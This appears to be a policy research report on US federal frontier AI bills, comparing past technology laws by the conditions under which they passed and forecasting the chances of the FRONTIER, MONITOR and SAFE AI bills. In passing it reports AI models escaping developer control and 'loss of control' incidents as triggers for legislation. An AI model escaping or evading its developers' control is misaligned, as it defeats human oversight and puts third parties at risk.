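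The two House sponsors of the AI bill seem to have had different motives. Obernolte, a Republican who had backed the moratorium, wanted to prevent a patchwork of state rules and had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him. Trahan, the Democrat who did, wrote that she was persuaded by Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. State laws therefore help explain why Obernolte was willing to accept safety rules, but not why Trahan accepted preemption.

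State laws also gave the sponsors text to work from. Bullock found that parts of the June draft's transparency section copied California's law almost word for word. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft appeared within weeks of the Illinois legislature passing its own frontier AI bill, though the sponsors had been negotiating for months by then.

The executive order may have made a bargain harder to reach, because companies have less reason to accept federal duties in exchange for preemption if they expect the Justice Department to weaken state laws for them. But the administration has also given companies a reason, unrelated to state laws, to want a federal statute. In June it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it. Developers might prefer a law with clear procedures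 to another sudden order.

Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). This makes it easier to get a federal floor, a minimum standard that states can exceed, through committee. It doesn't make the president more likely to sign one, since the president wants national rules that override state laws. Relief from state laws is also one of companies' main reasons to support a federal bill, and a floor gives them little of it.

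The Oil Pollution Act set a federal minimum that states could exceed, but Congress passed it only after the Exxon Valdez spill. Without a similar event, sponsors of the current AI bills may end up bargaining away their own federal minimum. Senator Barbara Boxer also wanted a minimum for chemical regulation, but she eventually gave it up in exchange for a stronger EPA and a list of exceptions to federal preemption.

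## Which conditions separate the bills that passed from those that failed?

In a comparison of ten technology laws with six proposals that failed or remain stuck, two conditions seem to separate the groups: the affected industry accepted the bill, and control had passed from the people who had blocked it. The Oil Pollution Act became law without either condition, though, and two proposals failed with one of them. The comparison includes unsuccessful bills because they may have had the same advantages as successful ones. The chemical safety law, for example, had industry support, pressure from state laws and a new committee chair, so its history alone can't show which of the three mattered.

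### Why a list of laws isn't enough

The bills that passed can't show on their own whether scandals predict passage, because failed bills may have followed scandals just as often. Suppose ten technology bills become law, eight of them after a scandal, and 500 similar bills fail in the same period. If 400 of the failed bills also followed a scandal, then 8 of the 408 bills with a scandal passed, as did 2 of the 102 without one. Both rates are 2%, so a scandal doesn't predict passage. If only 50 of the failed bills had followed a scandal, the rates would be 14% with one and 0.4% without.

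Successes also get more scrutiny. Historians and sponsors look for the event that explains a law, while few people search for the scandal that preceded a forgotten bill. A fair comparison needs rules that apply to both groups, and they should be precise enough for two readers to reach the same answers:

1. *Focusing event.* In the two years before the deciding vote, a single dated event caused or revealed the kind of harm the bill addresses, and a congressional committee held a hearing on it.
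2. *Industry acceptance.* The main trade groups or largest companies affected by the bill publicly supported its text.
3. *Must-pass vehicle.* At least one chamber passed a must-pass bill containing the text, even if negotiators later removed it.
4. *Change of gatekeeper.* Since an attempt in an earlier Congress died, a chamber where it died had changed parties, or a committee chair who publicly opposed it had lost the post.
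5. *Pressure from state laws.* States already regulated the same conduct, and affected companies asked Congress to replace those rules with a national law.
6. *Narrow scope.* The bill's duties all concern one named practice or product, and none requires companies to prevent a broad range of harms.

The deciding vote on a proposal that became law is the one that completed its passage. If the proposal failed, it is the last committee or floor vote that the proposal received or was due to receive.

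### Two popular bills, one new majority

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, or GINA, bars health insurers and employers from using people's genetic information against them. Representative Louise Slaughter, a New York Democrat, introduced the first version in 1995, and Senator Olympia Snowe, a Maine Republican, filed a companion bill in 1996. According to the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Timeline of the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA)*, the first version covered insurance but not employment, so the proposal grew before it passed.

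The Senate passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act 95 to 0 in 2003 and 98 to 0 in 2005. The House bills in those two Congresses never came to a vote (Williams, Sarata and Redhead, *Genetic discrimination*, 2007). President George W. Bush supported the idea, but employers' groups lobbied against it, and the Republicans who ran the House did not take it up.

Democrats won the House in the 2006 election, and Slaughter became chair of the Rules Committee. The new bill, H.R. 493, was introduced on January 16, 2007, and the House passed it on April 25, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Genetic Discrimination*. The Nation's *Banning Genetic Discrimination* gives the vote as 420 to 3. Nearly every Republican who voted supported the bill, which suggests that it could have passed years earlier if leaders had allowed a vote.

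GINA then stalled in the Senate, which had twice passed it unanimously. Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican, placed a hold because he feared that companies insuring their own workers could face two sets of lawsuits over the same conduct. In March 2008 the House tried instead to pass GINA as part of its mental health parity bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Genetic Nondiscrimination in Employment*. Negotiators later revised the text to address Coburn's objection. The Senate passed GINA as a separate bill on April 24 by 95 to 0, with the support of major insurance groups, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Senate passes genetic information bill* (2008). The House agreed on May 1 by 414 to 1, and Bush signed it on May 21.

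Genetic testing had also become more important, with tests available for about 300 diseases in 1995 and more than 1,500 by 2008. But that growth was gradual, and researchers had already finished sequencing the human genome in April 2003 (Jones and Smith, 2005, *Genetic Information*). The House ignored the bill for almost four more years, then passed it within four months of a new majority taking control. The change in majority explains that timing much better than advances in genetics do.

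The Email Privacy Act had just as much support in the House, the only chamber that passed it. It would have updated a 1986 law that let investigators obtain emails more than 180 days old from a provider without a warrant. Representatives Kevin Yoder, a Kansas Republican, and Jared Polis, a Colorado Democrat, introduced it in 2013 and again in 2015. The House Judiciary Committee approved it 28 to 0 in April 2016, and the full House passed it 419 to 0 two weeks later. Large technology companies supported it.

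The Securities and Exchange Commission and other civil agencies opposed the email bill because they can't apply for criminal warrants and wanted another way to get emails from providers. John Cornyn's Senate amendment to expand the FBI's access to records put the bill's sponsors in a harder position than GINA's sponsors had faced. Coburn had wanted to limit what GINA did, but Cornyn wanted to add a power that many of the email bill's supporters would have voted against.

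The bill was also less urgent than its vote suggested. In 2010 a federal appeals court had ruled that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of emails, and the big providers then began requiring one everywhere. Supporters wanted to write that practice into law, but most users already had the protection.

The House passed the bill a second time in 2017 and added the text to its annual defense bill in May 2018, but negotiators left it out of the final version. Republicans controlled the Senate throughout, and Chuck Grassley chaired its Judiciary Committee. By the time Democrats took the Senate in 2021, both original House sponsors had left Congress, Yoder after losing his seat and Polis to become governor of Colorado.

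The chamber that had blocked GINA got a new majority, while the Senate, which had blocked the Email Privacy Act, didn't. A Democratic Senate in 2017 might not have passed the email bill, since law enforcement agencies would still have objected. GINA also had the same House sponsor for all 13 years, which kept it ready until the majority changed.

### One duty or a long list of harms

The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) make a closer comparison. Both regulate online platforms and had sponsors from each party. Both also passed the Senate in 2024 and then died in the House.

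Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024, after students in Texas and New Jersey used AI to make fake nude images of classmates. The act makes it a crime to publish real or AI-generated intimate images without consent. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement.

The Senate passed the Take It Down Act by unanimous consent on December 3, 2024. Two weeks later, House leaders put it in a stopgap funding bill, but they dropped it along with most of the bill's other extra provisions after Donald Trump and Elon Musk attacked the bill. The sponsors reintroduced the act in January 2025. The Senate passed it in February, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2 on April 28, and Trump signed it on May 19. Meta, Google and other large platforms supported the act, and the first lady,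 Melania Trump, campaigned for it. Digital rights groups warned that false complaints would lead platforms to remove lawful images.

KOSA is older and would require more of platforms. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, introduced it in February 2022. It would give platforms a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms to minors, including eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety.

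A platform can tell whether it removed an image within 48 hours much more easily than it can tell whether a video feed contributed to a teenager's depression, or what would have been enough to prevent it. KOSA's supporters want its duty to be broad because companies could easily design around a list of banned features. Critics argue that platforms would respond by removing lawful speech about difficult subjects. Rand Paul called the text a "Pandora's box of unintended consequences" in the Senate debate of July 25, 2024, which appears in the Congressional Record as *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024* (2024), the title of the bill that carried KOSA.

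The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act five days later by 91 to 3. A House committee approved a different version that September, but Republican leaders, worried about censorship, never held a floor vote. The sponsors reintroduced the bill in May 2025. WSHU's *Blumenthal renews calls for a vote on Kids Online Safety Act* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Blumenthal used new testimony from Meta whistleblowers to press for a vote.

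The House then wrote its own bill, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which combined 12 measures, including a version of KOSA without the duty of care. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) reports that platforms would instead need "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against a shorter list of harms, such as sexual exploitation, threats of violence and the sale of drugs.

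 As that comparison of the two texts makes clear, the trade group NetChoice liked the House version better but still thought it unconstitutional.

The committee approved the KIDS Act on a party-line vote in March 2026. Its chair, Brett Guthrie, then reached a deal with the senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, that added privacy protections and let states keep stricter laws. The House passed the revised bill on June 29 by 267 to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Leaders used a fast-track procedure that requires support from two thirds of those voting, so the bill had only 11 votes to spare.

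Removing the duty of care made the bill easier to pass in the House but lost it the support of its Senate sponsors. On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA with the duty included. *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) describes the vote as unanimous. Blackburn told the committee that the Senate "cannot and will not accept" the House version, Broadband Breakfast reported. The bill had 75 cosponsors, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, enough to overcome a filibuster if leaders gave it floor time.

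Just before that autumn's recess for the midterm elections, Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, and Paul objected. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reports that members of both chambers still treated the duty of care as a red line. In November the Senate's proposed amendment to the defense bill included a different child-safety bill, from Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, that would let more victims of sexual exploitation sue platforms (Mollenkamp, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, 2026). On November 25 Congress had about three weeks left for a long list of unfinished work (Hagen, *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame duck*, 2026). KOSA will die for the third time unless it passes by early January.

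The midterms may not resolve the dispute. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. That puts two Democrats who want different bills in line to chair the responsible committees: Pallone, who negotiated the House text, and Maria Cantwell, who opposed it.

TAKE IT DOWN was narrow and had the platforms' support. The effects of these two advantages are hard to separate, since companies accept a specific duty more easily than an open-ended one. Narrowness alone doesn't seem to be enough, judging by S. 1837, a bill on the same subject that would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves. Mollenkamp reports that the Senate passed it in January 2026, but by mid-November the House hadn't taken it up.

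### Sixteen proposals under the same rules

The table adds the technology cases from earlier sections to these four. It leaves out the National AI Initiative Act and the moratorium on state AI laws, which put no significant duties on companies, and the limits on investment in China, which fall mainly on investors. The year shown is the year of the deciding vote.

| Proposal | Law? | Focusing event | Industry acceptance | Must-pass vehicle | Change of gatekeeper | State-law pressure | Narrow scope |
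|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil Pollution Act (1990) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| CAN-SPAM Act (2003) | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GINA (2008) | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity information sharing (2015) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chemical safety (2016) | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| CLOUD Act (2018) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
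| Cyberattack reporting (2022) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| TikTok sale-or-ban law (2024) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| GENIUS Act (2025) | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Location Privacy Protection Act (2012) | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| National data-breach standard (2018) | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
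| Email Privacy Act (2018) | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| General privacy law (2024) | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| GAIN AI Act (2025) | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| KOSA (2026) | Not yet | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |

Every condition has exceptions in both directions: at least one bill passed without it, and at least one failed or remains stuck with it.

Industry acceptance separates the two groups with the fewest exceptions. If GINA is counted as having it, eight of the ten laws did, compared with one of the six other proposals. The oil law passed without it after a spill made the bill very hard to resist. The TikTok law passed over the objections of the company it targeted, but that company was foreign-owned and its American competitors stood to gain.

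A change of gatekeeper preceded six of the ten laws and one of the six other proposals, the general privacy bill. Nancy Pelosi, who had objected to the 2022 version of that bill, lost control of the House floor in January 2023, but the Republicans who replaced her didn't pass a privacy bill either. The six laws include the CAN-SPAM Act because control of the Senate changed between the bill's failure in 2002 and its passage in 2003, but the Democrats who ran the Senate in 2002 weren't trying to stop it.

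Nine of the ten laws were narrow in scope, but so were four of the six other proposals. Narrow scope therefore separates the two groups less well than the laws alone suggest. It may still help, since two of the three broad bills have failed so far, and the third, on chemicals, took more than a decade to pass.

The other three conditions barely distinguish the groups. Focusing events preceded four of the ten laws and three of the six other proposals. Attachment to a must-pass bill and pressure from state laws were each present for four of the ten laws and two of the six others. A must-pass bill can still help. Without one, the CLOUD Act might have waited years for a vote. But inclusion in one chamber's must-pass bill is a weak predictor of whether the text will survive negotiations with the other chamber.

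### What the six conditions miss

Two pairs of proposals match on the listed conditions but had opposite outcomes. The CLOUD Act passed and the Email Privacy Act failed, although both proposed amending the same 1986 law, had the technology industry's support, and got into must-pass bills in the spring of 2018. The Justice Department wanted the CLOUD Act, while government investigators had resisted the Email Privacy Act for years. In the other pair, the White House supported GINA, which passed, and opposed the GAIN AI Act, which failed. Support from the executive branch may therefore belong on the list.

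The oil spill law and the data-breach standard also match, since both followed a famous failure and both industries wanted a national law that would override state rules. But a yes-or-no answer on whether a famous failure came first hides a difference between the two events. The Exxon Valdez spill left visible damage, while most Equifax victims couldn't trace any loss to the breach.

Adding visible damage and executive support as conditions would make the table fit the outcomes better, but that proves little, because enough conditions can explain any sixteen outcomes after the fact. Six yes-or-no conditions already allow 64 combinations, and these proposals cover only 13 of them.

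The numbers are also small enough for one judgement to matter. If industry acceptance had no connection with passage and its nine yeses were spread at random among the sixteen proposals, at least eight would fall on the ten laws about 2.4% of the time. If GINA counts as a no, because employers' groups had fought it, eight yeses remain, and the chance of at least seven falling on the laws is 5.9%. Testing six conditions also makes it more likely that at least one will show a strong result by chance. The sixteen proposals aren't a random sample, either. The failures are famous and most came close to passing, so the table can't show what separates a law from the thousands of bills that never get a hearing.

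Precise rules reduce the influence of hindsight but don't remove it, because someone still has to choose the rules. In January 2014 a chemical spill in West Virginia left about 300,000 people without safe tap water. The Senate cast the deciding vote on the chemical safety bill almost 29 months later, so the spill doesn't count as a focusing event for that law under the two-year limit, though it would if the limit were two and a half years.

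The timing of industry support also matters because companies may endorse a bill they already expect to pass. The insurers' support for GINA in April 2008 came a year after the House had passed it 420 to 3. Support at that stage is weaker evidence than support on the day a sponsor files the bill. A better test would record companies' positions at the start of a Congress and compare them with the bills' outcomes two years later.

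The two most promising conditions, a change of gatekeeper and industry support, tend to occur together. Of the six laws that followed a change of gatekeeper, all but the TikTok law had at least partial industry support. A new chair may get companies to negotiate, as James Inhofe's arrival helped to do on chemicals, or companies may already want a law that the old chair was blocking, as with stablecoins. Sixteen cases are too few to tell how much either condition would help without the other.

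## How do the current federal frontier AI bills measure up?

The three main frontier AI bills of 2026 lack industry acceptance, the condition that most clearly separates past technology bills that became law from those that failed. They will meet the other promising condition, a change of gatekeeper, in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. That should help at least one of them get a hearing and perhaps a committee vote. But the bills still need Republican help to get past a filibuster or President Trump's veto, so each is much more likely to fail than to become law in the next Congress.

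### What the three bills would do

Hashim and colleagues find the same basic structure in all three bills. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of the most advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The bills differ in who does the testing and in what a developer must show.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
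| Lead sponsors | Lori Trahan (D) | Adam Schiff (D) | Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) |
| Made public | Summary, November 19 | December 3 | Outline, November 19; discussion draft, early December |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| What a developer must meet | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Binding government standards |

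FRONTIER would require the least. Private auditors, called independent verification organisations, would assess developers. The July version required auditors to check whether a developer had reduced risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Competent auditors could easily disagree about whether a developer had met this standard.

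Schiff announced the MONITOR Act in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The licensing bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Three months earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

The SAFE AI Act would put the government's own evaluators there. They would test models before a company used them internally and before release, and the commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's existing AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated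 AI research.

SAFE also goes furthest on liability. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a company hacked by an escaped AI agent could presumably recover its losses. Civil penalties, which go to the government, are a weaker deterrent. According to the Washington Examiner, the June draft that became FRONTIER set them at $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

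SAFE's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months later. If the president signed the bill in July 2027, those later measures would start in January 2029, the month the next president takes office. FRONTIER's audits could also be slow to start, since ARI complained that the system in the July version would take years to set up.

In their September coalition letter, ARI and other groups treated binding standards, independent audits, and freedom for states to go further as a minimum. SAFE and MONITOR appear to meet all three terms. FRONTIER, the bill that companies would probably find easiest to accept, doesn't meet the requirement for binding standards.

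### How FRONTIER lost its Republican lead

Trahan's bill began as the Great American AI Act, the June draft she wrote with Republican Jay Obernolte. It made CAISI the main regulator. State attorneys general would help enforce it and could ask to see developers' confidential safety information. According to a fact sheet from Trahan's office, sharing enforcement with them would keep the law from depending on the federal government alone.

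The sponsors introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It moved CAISI's role to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write rules, receive incident reports and license the auditors. It also let the commerce secretary order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, even one used only inside the company. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* objects that the bill establishes the new post in a single line of its definitions, a thin basis for an agency with this much power.

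Developers would have had to report critical safety incidents, including theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control over a model. The escapes disclosed that same month would probably have counted.

The July bill had six sponsors from both parties. One of them, California Democrat Scott Peters, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that outside criticism had improved the bill. The technology policy group Public Knowledge endorsed it after the sponsors addressed the group's objections, according to Capitol Releases. ARI still wanted changes, partly because whistleblowers had no official way to report violations. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in Energy and Commerce.

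Trahan announced her November revision alone, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service that promised the full text later. The revision keeps stronger state laws in force, which helps with the groups that fought the earlier versions. Obernolte, the Republican who led those versions, is not formally on the new bill for now, though Trahan says she is still talking to him. The state-law provision may be the reason for his absence, or the two may only have coincided.

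### Older bills with the same ideas

Most of the main ideas have already been before Congress. In December 2024, a bipartisan group of senators introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office. The bill covered frontier models and the advanced chips and rented computing used to build them. It died within weeks, when the 118th Congress ended.

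MONITOR's approval requirement resembles one in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. That bill would keep an advanced system off the market until it met safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The Energy Department would run the programme, and its testers would look for ways to make a model misbehave. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the text of the bill, also presents the programme as a way to collect evidence for later regulation.

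Some narrower bills from 2026 contain parts of the larger ones:

- The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) names a Republican, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, as co-sponsor.
- The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their successors. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 AI company employees asked the government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. SAFE goes further, because it would let CAISI set limits.
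- A House Science Committee (2026) text would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation in the Commerce Department within 60 days of enactment.

### What changes in January

The 119th Congress ends at noon on January 3, 2027, and all of these bills lapse with it. In early December, the sponsors of the three main bills had about a month left. That is too little time to pass a bill that no committee has considered, so the recent texts are in practice drafts for the 120th Congress.

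Trahan, Schiff, Beyer and Jacobs will then be in the majority in their chambers. Trahan also sits on Energy and Commerce, which received the July bill, and its likely chair is a fellow Democrat, Frank Pallone. In a release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Beyer said the SAFE sponsors were drafting their text in coordination with the responsible committees. That coordination matters more than a long list of cosponsors, though it doesn't commit a chair to anything.

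The Senate committee's position is harder to judge. Its likely chair, Maria Cantwell, has her own AI bill with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. The bill would have CAISI work with industry on voluntary standards, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). They reintroduced it in February, before the spring and summer events that changed the debate, so it may not show what Cantwell would accept now. If it does, she wants much less than Schiff does.

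With 56 senators, the new Democratic majority needs at least four Republicans to end a filibuster. That is possible, since Hawley has already sponsored a bill as strict as MONITOR in some respects. A veto is a much bigger obstacle. Overriding one would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives, even if every Democrat voted to override. Trump's term outlasts the 120th Congress, so waiting until late in that Congress won't bring a different president.

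### What the president might sign

Trump's position is unclear because his administration's actions and statements conflict. In June he signed an order that lets developers give the government early access to some frontier models. It sets a limit of 30 days, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) quotes a clause stating that the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", which is the kind of requirement MONITOR would create.

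The administration has since gone beyond voluntary arrangements. It used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw a model, and its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's licensing would in effect formalise what the administration already does. That could make the bill easier for Trump to sign, but he may prefer powers he can use or drop at will. Existing practice can also make a law seem less urgent, as it did for the Email Privacy Act when the big email providers were already demanding warrants.

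Earlier in 2026, however, the White House opposed a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the state's Senate after the administration sent a letter against it. Utah's regular session ends in March, so the letter came before Anthropic announced Mythos in April. Bullock dates the administration's change of tone on AI risk from that announcement. Fiefia later unseated a state senator. Maloy, SAFE's only Republican, is also from Utah and stresses that SAFE leaves the state free to set its own safeguards.

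### The six conditions

Under the rules used for the sixteen older proposals, the bills will meet three of the six conditions in January. The first is a focusing event. The July incidents led to a Senate hearing in September, and they count as a focusing event for any deciding vote until July 2028, which covers most of the next Congress. But this condition did little to distinguish the older proposals that became law from those that failed.

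The bills will also have a change of gatekeeper, but this is a weaker advantage than it was for GINA, which one chamber's leaders had blocked for years. The July FRONTIER bill was less than six months old, had a Republican lead sponsor and hadn't clearly faced a hostile chair. The most important opponent may be the president, who will still be in office.

The third is pressure from state laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted. Companies have asked for national rules, but a federal floor gives them little of the relief they want.

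The current bills lack industry acceptance. Several leading companies say they want regulation, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman recently called for standards to keep people in control of advanced AI, but that is different from endorsing a bill's text. The best evidence of what a developer might accept is a draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and *Politico* published in October. It would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

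So at least one major developer has accepted a blocking power in principle. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are today. Anthropic said it would revise the draft after such criticism, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Others in the industry objected even to the audits in the June draft.

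The AI bills aren't attached to a must-pass bill either. They came too late for the fiscal 2027 defense bill, which negotiators had nearly finished by early December. Democrats will lead the committees that write the next one in 2027. A president has more to lose by vetoing a must-pass bill, but Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 defense bill.

The last condition is narrow scope, which SAFE and MONITOR clearly lack. FRONTIER comes closer to meeting it because it relies on plans, audits and reports. But under its July version, auditors would judge a developer's protection against catastrophic risks in general, so it probably fails too.

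Of the sixteen older proposals, the current AI bills most closely resemble the general privacy law, which failed. The only difference is that the privacy law had no focusing event. If the main companies endorsed one of the AI bills, its closest match would become the 2016 chemical safety law, which passed. No other single change so clearly shifts the closest match from a proposal that failed to one that passed, though sixteen cases can't show that industry support would decide the outcome.

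### Voters and campaign money

Public opinion and election spending could both change what legislators are willing to do, though neither is among the six conditions. A poll published with Hashim and colleagues' coverage found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. Politicians have noticed, with Moran arguing that Republicans should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let the country move fast, and Trahan telling Democrats not to wait until 2028. But a senator can't tell from support for a slowdown which of three bills to vote for, and Smith notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the midterm campaign.

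Political spending on AI is also less one-sided than the cryptocurrency spending that preceded the GENIUS Act. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from technology investors and executives, favours light national rules. Public First, a rival network, supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Transformer, the publication Hashim writes for, predicts that AI spending in 2028 will far exceed the midterm total. Members of Congress who fear attacks from either side may find it safest to avoid a vote.

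### From a base rate to a rough forecast

About 1.7% of the bills introduced in the 118th Congress became law under their own numbers. That figure includes minor bills, whose odds of becoming law are more than six times those of other bills, according to González-Aller. If a tenth of all bills are minor, the rate for other bills is about 1.1%. Counting bills that pass inside other laws roughly doubles that rate, so a substantive bill starts with about a 2% chance.

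| Factor | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor in the majority | Slightly up | Better odds than a minority sponsor |
| Sponsor on the main committee (FRONTIER only) | Slightly up | More likely to leave committee |
| Recent incidents and public concern | Up | More hearings and pressure for a vote |
| Organised groups with specific demands | Up | Committees favour varied support |
| No company support for the text | Down | Rare among past technology laws |
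| One Republican sponsor or none | Down | The Senate needs at least four |
| President's preference for voluntary rules | Strongly down | He could veto a bill, and an override is unlikely |
| Broad duties | Down | More to negotiate and more opponents |
| Earlier filings | About zero | At most one previous attempt |

Even the best-measured of these adjustments is small. Bills with a majority-party sponsor have about 1.7 times the odds of bills with a minority-party sponsor, but the base rate already includes bills from both parties. If each party sponsored half the bills, a majority-party bill would have about 1.26 times the average odds, which would raise a 2% chance to 2.5%.

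The larger adjustments are guesses. If the favourable factors multiply the odds by ten and the unfavourable ones halve them, the chance is about 9%. If the two sets of factors instead multiply and divide the odds by four, it is back at 2%. Past bills can't show which estimate is better, because the sixteen technology proposals are too few to supply reliable multipliers. The factors also overlap. An active chair tends to attract groups as well as cosponsors, so multiplying separate estimates counts some of the same advantage twice.

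The most important missing estimate is how a hostile president affects a bill's chances. González-Aller includes a variable for divided government, but it appears to mean that different parties control the House and Senate. In 2027 one party will control both chambers and the other will hold the White House, so the coefficient for that variable doesn't apply to these bills.

Congress is unlikely to enact more than one of the three bills, so the chance that one of them becomes law is roughly the sum of their individual chances. If each had a 4% chance, the combined chance would be about 12%. A smaller measure, such as one that gives CAISI a permanent legal basis, has better prospects than any of the three. The CAISI measure would require little of companies, members of both parties have sponsored versions of it, and it would fit easily into a defense bill. Unlike the three bills, it would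 not include the power to block a model.

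## Which drafting choices would help a frontier AI bill, and at what cost?

Requiring less of developers is the drafting change most likely to get a frontier AI bill enacted, but it also sacrifices the most safety. In the clearest example, California's governor vetoed a frontier AI bill in 2024 and signed a much weaker one by the same author a year later. Sponsors can also make changes that sacrifice less safety, such as writing sections that can stand alone, but there is less evidence that these help.

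### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both California bills. SB 1047 passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9 in August 2024, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

The table compares the vetoed text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), with the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). Both bills measure a model's size by the number of calculations, or operations, used to train it.

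| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train, some modified versions, and operators of large computing clusters | Models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers earning over $500 million a year |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
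| Liability | The attorney general could seek damages, including punitive damages | Civil penalties only |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down fully before they start training it | No duty |
| Audits | Yearly outside audit from 2026 | No duty, but the framework must describe any use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
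| Whistleblowers | All employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for critical safety risks |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

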